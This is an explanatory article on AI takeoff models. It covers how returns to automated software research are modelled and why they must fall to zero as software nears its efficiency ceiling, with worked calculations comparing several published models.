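# How AI takeoff models make research returns fall as software nears its efficiency limit

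## The feedback parameter and the ceiling

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI systems would improve once they do the research that improves them. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Recent models are narrower, and most use an equation from growth economics, with AI systems in place of human researchers, to calculate whether each improvement arrives sooner than the one before.

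Whether AI progress speeds up or fades depends largely on the returns to software research, usually written r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that progress fades if r is below 1, keeps its speed if r is 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Software running on a given set of chips cannot improve forever, so r has to fall as the software nears its limit, where r is zero. Two models can have the same starting r and the same limit but differ on most of what happens in between, because r falls differently in each. Some models leave out the fall altogether.

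AI does not yet do all AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The takeoff models mostly start later, when AI can do all of the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, call AI that has reached that point ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation).

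### What it means for software to double

AI improves because developers use more computing power and better software. "Software" here means everything except the chips: training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the code that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay by Ho and Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI, measures software efficiency by how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If a 2025 model needs a third of the compute that a 2024 model needed for the same performance, software efficiency has tripled. If the developer also has four times as many chips, it can train as though it had twelve times the previous year's compute. Researchers call the product of compute and software efficiency "effective compute". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson,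 Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts its recent growth at 4.2 times a year from compute and 3 times from algorithms, which the paper rounds to a combined tenfold.

Between 2019 and 2026, software improvements alone reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

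A feedback loop needs a slightly different unit, because it feeds back research labour. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI. An improvement that makes the AI cleverer or quicker also counts as one doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the copies would. They admit that this conversion is speculative, since nobody knows very well how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth. If a stock of chips runs 1,000 AI researchers on the first day, when the software level is S = 1, then at S = 8 the same chips do the work of 8,000, whether as 8,000 copies or as fewer and better ones. That is three doublings, or 0.9 of an order of magnitude (OOM), since one OOM is a factor of ten and takes 3.32 doublings.

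Holding the chips fixed is a simplification that isolates the feedback loop that can run fastest. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress that comes from software alone, on fixed chips.

### The loop

Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, and that research produces better software. Whether this loop speeds up depends on whether the AI research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

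Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the race with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The easy ideas are now gone, so suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the work triples while the workforce only doubles, so progress fizzles out.

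If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waits become 2 months, 1.5 months, then a little over 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. If the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, the wait stays constant because the workforce doubles too. This is the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress.

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The fizzling example has an r of about 0.63, and the accelerating one has an r of about 1.7. The tipping point is r = 1.

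### The law of motion and the doubling rule

The toy example leaves out two things: researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, and research needs chips for experiments as well as labour. Davidson and Houlden put both in. They start from a standard equation of growth economics, due to Charles Jones, in which new ideas come from research effort but get harder to find:

rate of change of S = a × (research input)^λ × S^(1−β)

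research input = (labour)^α × (chips for experiments)^(1−α)

labour = d × S

Here a and d are constants that set the units and the starting speed. The work is in the three exponents.

- λ (lambda) stands for duplicated effort. At Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.6, doubling the research input at one moment raises the output of that moment by a factor of 1.5.
- α (alpha) is labour's share in research, as against experiments. They use 0.5.
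- β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. At their implied median of 0.25, each doubling of software would slow its proportional growth by 16% if research input stayed the same.

The pace of progress is the proportional growth rate of software, the rate of change of S divided by S. Dividing the first equation by S turns S^(1−β) into S^(−β). The chips do not change and labour rises in step with S, so research input rises as S^α, and its contribution to the pace as S^(λα). Put together:

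pace = constant × S^(λα − β)

The larger workforce adds λα to the exponent, and the harder ideas subtract β. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα, which is the number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles at once, and r for the ratio λα/β. Since β equals p/r, the exponent becomes p − p/r, so **each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1 − 1/r))**.

The renaming is useful because r can be estimated roughly from historical data, while λ, α and β are hard to estimate separately. When software and the number of researchers have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates can come from data on the era of human researchers.

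With p = 0.3 the rule gives the following results, if r stays put and the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Pace after one doubling | Pace after ten doublings (3 OOMs) | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 times the start | 0.59 times | 383 days |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged | 300 days |
| 2 | 1.11 times | 2.83 times | 196 days |

These numbers are more modest than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests because of p. At p = 0.3, doubling the pace takes ten times the labour. Eth and Davidson, who ignore duplicated effort in their illustrations (in effect setting p to 1), find that each doubling takes 63% as long as the last at r = 3 and 35% longer at r = 0.7. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes 87% as long at r = 3 and 9% longer at r = 0.7. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and p affects how sharply it does so.

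The second equation multiplies labour and chips together, which assumes that labour can partly substitute for missing experiments. A hundred times the labour on the same chips still gives ten times the research input. Ho and Whitfill point out that if experiments are a hard bottleneck, extra labour stops helping beyond some point and the feedback loop breaks, whatever the other exponents are.

### Other quantities under the same letter

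The letter r means different things in different papers. Ho and Whitfill use it for λ/β, with no share for labour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does the same and takes the ratio from a 2020 study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord uses r for the exponent in a simpler equation, where the rate of change of capability is proportional to capability raised to the power r. Cunningham and colleagues do not use r and instead state their condition in terms of a "total elasticity", the percentage rise in the rate of change of software when software rises by 1%.

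Davidson and Houlden's median exponents (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25) give a different number under each convention:

| Source | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | λα/β | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | λ/β | 2.4 |
| Ord | 1 + λ − β | 1.35 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 + λα − β | 1.05 |

The difference can reverse a conclusion. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI, which suggests that progress would accelerate. But Ho and Whitfill add that with a fixed stock of chips, the number to compare with 1 is λ/β times labour's share, which they put at about a third. The same estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the feedback loop dies out. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already includes a much smaller discount for fixed chips. From here on, r always means λα/β.

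### Why r must reach zero

The law of motion sets no limit on how far software can improve. Even at r = 0.8, software keeps doubling, though each doubling takes longer than the last. Ord notes that this follows from the form of the equation. Power laws are scale-free, so diminishing returns of this kind can slow growth but cannot stop it at any particular level.

Real software does have a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden argue that no program will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. Eth and Davidson argue more formally that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite, though enormous, number of distinct programs, so one of them must be the best. Individual components can be close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency,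 research can at most double that efficiency.

The ceiling, or effective limit, is the highest software efficiency attainable on the given hardware. It may be lower than the limit of intelligence itself. Ord lists several lower limits that might be reached first, including the best that neural networks can do and the best that the available training data allow.

At the ceiling r must be zero, because r is the number of times software doubles when research doubles, and at the ceiling more research produces no improvement. The doubling rule gives the same result, since 1 − 1/r goes to minus infinity as r goes to zero, and the pace drops to nothing. The rule can also be used in reverse to find the r implied by any model with a ceiling, even if r doesn't appear in the model. If e is the slope of the model's pace against its software level, with both on logarithmic scales, the implied r is p/(p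 − e). A flat pace gives r = 1, and a pace that falls very steeply gives an r near zero.

Acceleration therefore ends before software reaches the ceiling. If r starts above 1 and changes continuously until it reaches 0, it must pass through 1 first. Once r is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh the feedback and progress slows.

Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above ASARA, using "a fair amount of guesswork", and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put it at about 12. Neither estimate determines how r changes as software approaches the ceiling, so neither is enough to locate the crossing. Davidson and Houlden say returns might worsen far below the ceiling, perhaps because many of the remaining gains need huge experiments that nobody has the chips to run. They also say r might stay near its starting value until software is within one OOM of the limit.

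Suppose the ceiling is 11 OOMs up and r starts at 2.5. If r holds at 2.5 for ten OOMs and then collapses, the pace of progress climbs to about 63 times its starting value. If r holds for only two OOMs and then drops below 1 for good, the pace never exceeds 2.3 times its starting value. The ceiling is equally far away in both cases, so its distance alone does not determine how large the explosion would be.

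### Two yardsticks and a common start

Two points on the curve make the models comparable. The peak is the software level at which the pace is highest, where r passes down through 1 and acceleration ends. The return point comes later, when the pace has fallen back to what it was at the start of the loop. Between them progress is slowing but still faster than on the first day, so a model that reported only its peak would understate how much ground the loop covers quickly. Past the return point software goes on improving, more and more slowly. (Slow is relative here. On Davidson and Houlden's median guess, software progress on the day ASARA arrives is already eight times as fast as in recent years.)

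Both points are measured in OOMs of software above the start, not in months, so the initial speed does not affect them. In models where r depends only on the software level, p does not affect them either. A larger p makes the peak higher, but the peak still occurs at the same software level.

Every model gets the same starting values, taken from Davidson and Houlden:

- p = 0.3.
- The ceiling is 11 OOMs above the starting level. That is 36.5 doublings, or a factor of a hundred billion.
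- The starting returns, r0, are either 1.2 or 2.5.

The lower r0 is Davidson and Houlden's median. They describe the higher one, 2.5, as close to their median among the cases where r is above 1. That is a little generous, because they sample r from a distribution spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, and the median of the values above 1 is about 1.9. A value of 2.5 is therefore better read as a favourable case than a typical one.

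The first doubling of software raises the pace by 3.5% at r0 = 1.2 and by 13% at r0 = 2.5. If r never fell, doubling the pace would take twenty software doublings, or about 6 OOMs, at r0 = 1.2, and between five and six doublings at r0 = 2.5.

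## Models with constant returns and no ceiling

The simplest takeoff models keep r constant. If r is above 1, the level of software in the equations becomes infinite on a definite date.

### Infinite software in finite time

At r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling of software takes 96.6% as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days, the second takes 29 and the third 28. These times form a geometric series with a ratio below 1, so infinitely many doublings take a finite amount of time. The total is 1/(1 − 0.966), or 29.4, times the length of the first doubling, so with a 30-day first doubling, software becomes infinite in the model about 2.4 years after the start.

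The equation gives the same answer. Write k for the pace at the start and ε for p(1 − 1/r). Then:

rate of change of S = k × S^(1+ε)

S = (1 − εkt)^(−1/ε)

When the time t reaches 1/(εk), the bracket is zero and S becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and it occurs for any r above 1 because ε is then positive. At exactly r = 1, growth is exponential and S stays finite. At r = 2.5, the singularity comes after 8.5 times the first wait, or 256 days.

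Nobody expects software to become infinitely efficient, so the important quantity is how much of the calculated time to the singularity falls after software passes its ceiling. At r = 1.2, software passes the 11-OOM ceiling after 633 days, and for the remaining 248 days before the singularity the calculation covers software that cannot exist. At r = 2.5, software passes the ceiling less than three days before the singularity.

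### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released a much more detailed model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages in which AI takes over coding, then takes over research taste, and then improves itself without human help. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

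Research effort in this model is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput. Throughput depends on coding labour and on chips for running experiments, so better coding helps less and less once chips are the bottleneck. Better taste keeps helping, because it gets more out of each experiment. Software efficiency then follows an equation of the same family as Davidson and Houlden's:

rate of change of S = research effort × S^(1−β)

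The exponent β, which sets how quickly research gets harder, stays constant throughout a run. Each doubling of effective compute doubles the AI's taste m times. If coding and chips stay fixed, research effort grows as S^m and the pace as S^(m−β). The loop therefore sustains itself if m is greater than β, a case the modellers call a "taste-only singularity". The ratio m/β is the equivalent of r, since it is the number of times taste doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

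The median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so m/β is 0.79. At these values, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the last. The median case therefore has no singularity, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, revised the model to include the time it takes to retrain an AI model before new algorithms have any effect. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, but new evidence on research taste had the opposite effect. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of the gap between top and median researchers from 3.7 times to 4 times. Kokotajlo was already using 3 and 4. If everything else stays at the December medians, a rough calculation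 puts m/β at 0.91 with Lifland's numbers and 1.19 with Kokotajlo's, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

The model limits research taste, but its equation for software efficiency has no ceiling term. In the third stage AI levels off at the "limits of intelligence", and a reply in the discussion under the December post explains that limits on research taste make it grow more slowly than the simple formula implies. If taste reached its maximum while chips stayed fixed, research effort would stop growing, but software efficiency would keep rising without limit, roughly as the cube of time (1/0.315 is 3.2). Its percentage growth rate would steadily fall. The analysis behind the 38% omits the cap on taste to keep the mathematics simple.

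### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cut it down to eight in a research note of February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The equation is:

rate of change of S = (human labour / human-only share of tasks)^h × chips^ζ × S^(1−β)

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same staff do ten times as much research, and at 99% they do a hundred times as much. The automated share rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. β stays constant within each run, at a value between 0.3 and 1, and S has no ceiling.

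Kwa left out full automation and superhuman taste to be conservative. He notes that growth in this model cannot become faster than exponential unless the inputs do. His parameter ranges support this. The labour exponent h is at most 0.35, and the human-only share shrinks no faster than S^(−0.67), so the feedback adds at most 0.23 to the exponent on the pace. Rising difficulty subtracts at least 0.3. The equivalent of r therefore never exceeds 0.78.

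In most simulations software still becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, according to the note's introduction, though a later passage puts the upper end at a hundred million. These gains of three to eight OOMs don't require a self-sustaining loop, because the model's inputs also grow. Until 2029 chips grow 2.6-fold and human staff double each year, and both keep growing after that. The gains are also measured from January 2026, years before the model predicts 99% automation in 2032, so only part of them would use up the distance between full automation and the ceiling.

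### Tadepalli's two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) keeps returns constant but splits them in two. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation measures all research labour in one unit, so enough weak researchers always equal a brilliant one. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

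In his model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for neglecting another. AI can progress in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is how much work a given stock of chips does on those tasks.

Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency does, AI work becomes plentiful on the automated tasks while people hold up the rest, which economists know as the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Tadepalli gives each its own returns:

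efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ and β stand for duplicated effort and rising difficulty. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines progress, so an explosion requires both to be above 1.

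He estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 natural-log units a year, on a weighted average of four estimates. The most heavily weighted estimate tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown by about 0.86 units a year, which makes the efficiency returns 1.07.

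Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that only people could do before. He calculates capability returns of 3.45.

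Both numbers are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which means recalculating the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The results of 200,000 draws were:

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to span the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out chips for experiments, which Tadepalli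 calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### An infinite explosion under a finite ceiling

Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion by what happens as the level of technology goes to infinity. A further 1% rise in technology must still raise the pace of progress by at least some fixed percentage, however advanced the technology already is. In his model, this is equivalent to technology becoming infinite in finite time. If software has a ceiling, efficiency returns must eventually fall to zero, so no draw can meet the definition taken literally, and the share of draws that meet it falls from 49% to 0%.

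Tadepalli also gives a local condition, under which progress is accelerating at a given level of technology if a small further improvement would raise the pace. His growth rates come from recent years, so the 49% is best read as a weaker claim about the share of draws in which returns like today's would eventually speed progress up if they lasted. They might not have to last long. At his central values, each tenfold gain in efficiency shifts the balance between the two bottlenecks by a factor of about 26, so the long-run pattern should emerge within a few OOMs, far below a ceiling 11 OOMs up.

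The speed-up could still be slight. If AI took over the remaining human tasks, only the efficiency condition would matter. With efficiency returns constant at 1.07 and p = 0.3, the pace would then rise by only 64% over the 11 OOMs. Tadepalli's definition counts this as an explosion because the equation goes to infinity if nothing stops it. With a ceiling, it would be a mild acceleration over several years, if the first doubling took a month. When returns are this close to 1, the fact that they exceed it is little guide to the size of the speed-up.

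(Tadepalli's own model never reaches full automation, and he says that a different model would be needed for what follows it.)

### The case for fitting only part of the path

A model with no ceiling can still be accurate when software is far below the real ceiling. The AI Futures modellers say they leave out the limits of intelligence because these "usually don't greatly affect the takeoff to ASI". They define ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If ASI is a few orders of magnitude above the starting point and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude above the starting point, the path to ASI may look much the same whether or not the model includes a ceiling.

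This defence is fairly good for dates, because a forecaster who got the decline in r badly wrong would still be off by only a few months. If the first doubling takes 30 days, a milestone ten doublings (3 OOMs) above the start arrives after 300 days if r stays at 1, 258 days if it stays at 1.2, and 182 days if it stays at 2.5.

The defence does not cover the size of the explosion. How far software accelerates and how fast it is moving at the peak depend on where r falls below 1, which never happens in a model with constant returns. The assumption of constant returns matters more for the lower starting value, because an r of 1.2 has to fall by only a sixth before acceleration ends, compared with 60% for an r of 2.5.

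### A hard wall

The smallest change that makes these models finite is to add a ceiling and keep r constant at r0 below it, so that the pace follows the doubling rule until software reaches the ceiling. At that point r drops to zero and software stops improving. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which starts from a historical rate of efficiency gains of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, already has a parameter for an "algorithmic progress limit".

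With the wall at 11 OOMs, p = 0.3 and a first doubling of 30 days, the two starting values give:

| r0 | Pace at the wall | Time to reach it | First tenfold gain | Last tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.5 times the start | 633 days | 96 days | 30 days |
| 2.5 | 95 times the start | 253 days | 87 days | 33 hours |

The peak and the return point are both at 11 OOMs, whichever starting value is used. Progress accelerates until software reaches the ceiling and then stops, so there is no period when it is slowing but still fast. The starting returns affect how soon software reaches the ceiling and how fast it is improving when it does, but not how far it gets. Even a loop that fizzles reaches the ceiling, though at r = 0.8 this takes nearly nine years, and by then the pace has fallen to 15% of its starting value. No loop can accelerate past the ceiling, so no other way of lowering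 r could give more than 11 OOMs.

It is hard to see why software would behave like this. Research would have to be as productive with one doubling left to find as it was with 36 left. At r0 = 2.5, the final tenfold gain would be the fastest, even though it would consist of the last and presumably most obscure improvements. Software also has many parts, which are unlikely to reach their limits at the same time. Kernels might reach theirs while training algorithms could still improve a lot, and each part that reached its limit would leave fewer gains for the remaining research. A hard limit would also come without warning, because r measured the day before would still be 2.5, the same as at the start.

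## Davidson and Houlden's straight-line decline in returns

A ceiling distorts the model less if r starts falling from the start. Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, chosen so that r reaches zero exactly when software reaches the ceiling. r therefore falls in a straight line from r0 to zero when plotted against the number of doublings.

With the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude (36.5 doublings) above the starting efficiency, r falls by 0.033 per doubling if it starts at 1.2 and by 0.068 if it starts at 2.5. In both cases, r has fallen to half its starting value after 5.5 orders of magnitude, when software is about 300,000 times as efficient as at the start and the ceiling is about 300,000 times higher still.

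### The four lines of code

In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one reader worried that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. Davidson answered that the model is "literally four lines of code" and that the paper is long because the inputs are hard to estimate. The four lines are:

next software level = 2 × software level

next time = time + doubling time

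next doubling time = 2^(p(1/r − 1)) × doubling time

next r = r − r0 / (number of doublings from start to ceiling)

The first line moves software up by one doubling, and the second adds the days it took. The third uses the inverse of the doubling rule from the law of motion, since a faster pace means a shorter doubling time. The fourth lowers r. The user must supply four numbers: the length of the first doubling, the number of doublings to the ceiling, r0 and p.

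The first steps are easy to run by hand. Take r0 = 1.2, p = 0.3 and a first doubling of 30 days. The exponent in the third line is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, and 2^(−0.05) is 0.966, so the second doubling takes 28.98 days. The fourth line then lowers r to 1.167. On the next pass the exponent is −0.043, the multiplier is 0.971, and the third doubling takes 28.13 days. Carrying on in the same way gives:

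| Doublings so far | Software level | Day | r | Length of the next doubling (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.200 | 30.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 1.167 | 28.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 59 | 1.134 | 28.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 87 | 1.101 | 27.44 |
| 6 | 64 | 168 | 1.003 | 26.38 |
| 7 | 128 | 194 | 0.970 | 26.36 |
| 8 | 256 | 221 | 0.937 | 26.53 |

The waits shrink by a little less each time, stop shrinking when r is about 1, and then lengthen. At r0 = 2.5, the first four waits are 30, 26.5, 23.4 and 20.8 days, and r has fallen only to 2.29 when the fourth begins.

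The decline in r has little effect on when the early doublings occur. At r0 = 1.2, ten doublings take 274 days, compared with 258 if r never fell. At r0 = 2.5, they take 186 days, compared with 182.

(Anyone who runs the published code at its median settings will get slightly different numbers. Davidson and Houlden express the distance to the ceiling as 11 years of progress at recent rates and convert it at four doublings a year, which makes 44 doublings instead of 36.5.)

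### What the line assumes about research

The code keeps p fixed, and r is p/β, so the whole decline comes from β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. If r falls in a straight line, β rises along a curve that steepens without limit. At r0 = 1.2 it is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 halfway up and 2.75 with one OOM left. In terms of research, if the research input stayed the same, a doubling of software would slow further progress by 16% at the start, 29% halfway up and 85% with one OOM to go. (The paper also describes r in words, and on that description halving r halves the pace at once, which the code does not do.)

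A fixed p is a strong assumption over such a wide range. It implies that doubling the AI workforce multiplies the pace by the same 1.23 whether the workforce is a thousand or a hundred trillion. Davidson concedes in the discussion that this is wildly unrealistic for literal copies. He argues that most of the extra "copies" in the model represent cleverer AI, and that the benefit of extra cleverness may persist even where the benefit of extra copies would not. He hopes that the two simplifications roughly cancel out.

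The paper expects r to fall because returns in most fields of research are worse than in AI software, so software may come to resemble the average field as it matures. The paper gives no evidence that the fall follows a straight line. The main advantage of a straight line is that it needs only r0 and the distance to the ceiling, both of which the model already requires. Any other shape would need at least one more number that nobody has measured.

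### Where acceleration ends

Davidson and Houlden run the code instead of solving its equations analytically. The formulas below and the numbers from them are calculated from the four lines and do not appear in the paper.

Write x for the fraction of the logarithmic distance that software has covered, so that x is 0 at the start and 1 at the ceiling. The straight line is then

r = r0 × (1 − x)

Progress accelerates while r is above 1, so the peak is where r0 × (1 − x) = 1, which gives

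x at the peak = 1 − 1/r0

At r0 = 1.2, the peak comes one sixth of the way to the limit, after 1.8 of the 11 OOMs. At r0 = 2.5, it comes 60% of the way, after 6.6 OOMs. With the hard wall, the peak came at 11 OOMs in both cases.

The formula for the peak includes neither p nor the speed of the first doubling. Changing the initial speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor at every software level, and changing p makes the rise and fall steeper or gentler without moving the peak. The peak also stays at the same software level in Davidson and Houlden's variant for retraining, in which AI developers use part of each software gain to shorten their training runs. That variant makes every speed-up and slow-down milder, but doesn't turn one into the other.

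(The code itself turns one step late. The formula puts the peak 6.1 doublings up, inside the seventh doubling, but the fastest doubling in the table is the eighth. This is because the third line uses the value of r from before the latest subtraction.)

The peak is very sensitive to r0 when r0 is close to 1. Raising r0 from 1.2 to 1.3 moves the peak from 1.8 OOMs to 2.5, while raising it from 2.5 to 2.6 moves the peak by less than 0.2 OOMs. Even at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, acceleration ends after 7.9 OOMs, more than three OOMs before the efficiency limit.

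The positions of the two peaks are proportional to the distance to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 6 OOMs up instead of 11, the peaks would come at 1.0 and 3.6 OOMs, and with a ceiling at 16 they would come at 2.7 and 9.6. With a straight-line decline, the assumed ceiling changes r from the second doubling onwards, whereas under the hard wall it had no effect until software hit it.

### The pace along the way

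By the doubling rule, the slope of the pace against the software level, on logarithmic scales, is p(1 − 1/r). Putting in the straight line for r and adding up the slope from the start to x gives

ln(pace / starting pace) = p × L × (x + ln(1 − x)/r0)

Here L is the distance to the ceiling in natural-log units, which is 25.3 for 11 OOMs. The x inside the bracket represents the growing workforce, which by itself would raise the pace about 2,000-fold by the time software reached the ceiling. The other term represents the growing difficulty of research. It is negative and goes to minus infinity as x approaches 1, so it always outweighs the workforce term eventually.

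With p = 0.3, the formula gives the following path:

| OOMs above the start | r, from 1.2 | Pace relative to the start | r, from 2.5 | Pace relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 2.05 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.59 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.14 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

At r0 = 1.2 the pace never rises more than 12% above its starting value, so the feedback adds very little to the eightfold speed-up that comes with ASARA itself. This technically counts as a software intelligence explosion, but an observer might struggle to notice the acceleration. At r0 = 2.5 the pace peaks at 5.9 times its starting value, far below the 95 times that the same r0 produces with a hard wall.

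Software never reaches the ceiling in either case, because doubling times lengthen so quickly near it that the total time needed is infinite. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r0 = 1.2, a doubling at the pace software has at 10 OOMs would take more than three centuries. At r0 = 2.5, it would take only 44 days at 10 OOMs, but about 70 years at 10.9. The starting returns therefore affect how far software gets in any period people care about, as well as how fast it gets there, whereas with a hard wall they affect only the speed.

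### The return point

The pace is back at its starting value when the bracket in the formula is zero. Rearranged, the condition is

x = 1 − exp(−r0 × x)

One solution is x = 0, the start. If r0 is above 1, a second solution exists and has to be found by trial and error. For r0 = 1.2 it is 0.314, so the return point is 3.5 OOMs above the start. For r0 = 2.5 it is 0.893, or 9.8 OOMs. As with the peak, p does not affect the solutions, because it multiplies the whole bracket, which is zero.

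Epidemiologists use the same equation to calculate how many people an epidemic will infect. In the simplest model of an outbreak, the basic reproduction number is how many people each case infects at first. As more people become immune, each case infects fewer. New infections stop outnumbering recoveries once the share of people who have caught the disease reaches 1 minus 1 over the reproduction number. This share is called the herd immunity threshold, and its formula has the same form as the one for the peak. Many people are still infectious at that point, so the total infected rises past the threshold before the outbreak ends. A disease with a reproduction number of 1.2 eventually infects 31% of the population, and one with 2.5 infects 89%.

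The correspondence with an epidemic model is exact. Starting returns correspond to the reproduction number, the distance covered to the share of people who have ever been infected, and the logarithm of the pace to the number of people infected at the time. This also explains why the loop makes so much progress after its peak. Progress is fastest at the peak, and software must improve a good deal further before that speed is lost. At r0 = 1.2, nearly half of the fast stretch comes after acceleration has ended, and at r0 = 2.5, about a third does.

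The comparison fails in one respect, because an epidemic is over at its final size, while software at the return point is still improving as fast as it was on the day ASARA arrived. After that point, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

### Bending the line

Davidson and Houlden warn that the straight-line assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction", since r could fall much sooner or much later.

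In the online discussion, Davidson leans towards returns falling earlier than the straight line implies. If r starts at 4 with the limits 15 OOMs away, he says there is a good chance that it would fall below 1 after only a few OOMs, whereas the straight line keeps it above 1 for 11.25 OOMs. He concludes that the model is too aggressive on this point, but accepts that his estimates of the distance to the limits may be too conservative, which would be an error in the opposite direction.

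A simple way to test how much the shape matters is to bend the line with one extra number, q:

r = r0 × (1 − x)^q

With q = 1 this is the straight line. A larger q makes r fall early and then flatten out, and a smaller q makes it hold up for longer and then drop. Halfway to the ceiling, r has kept 25% of its starting value if q is 2, 50% if q is 1 and 71% if q is ½. As q goes to zero, the curve turns into the hard wall. The peak moves to

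x at the peak = 1 − r0^(−1/q)

and the same method as before gives the return point and the highest pace.

| r0 | q | Peak (OOMs) | Return point (OOMs) | Highest pace relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.06 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.12 |
| 1.2 | ½ | 3.4 | 6.1 | 1.23 |
| 1.2 | hard wall | 11 | 11 | 3.5 |
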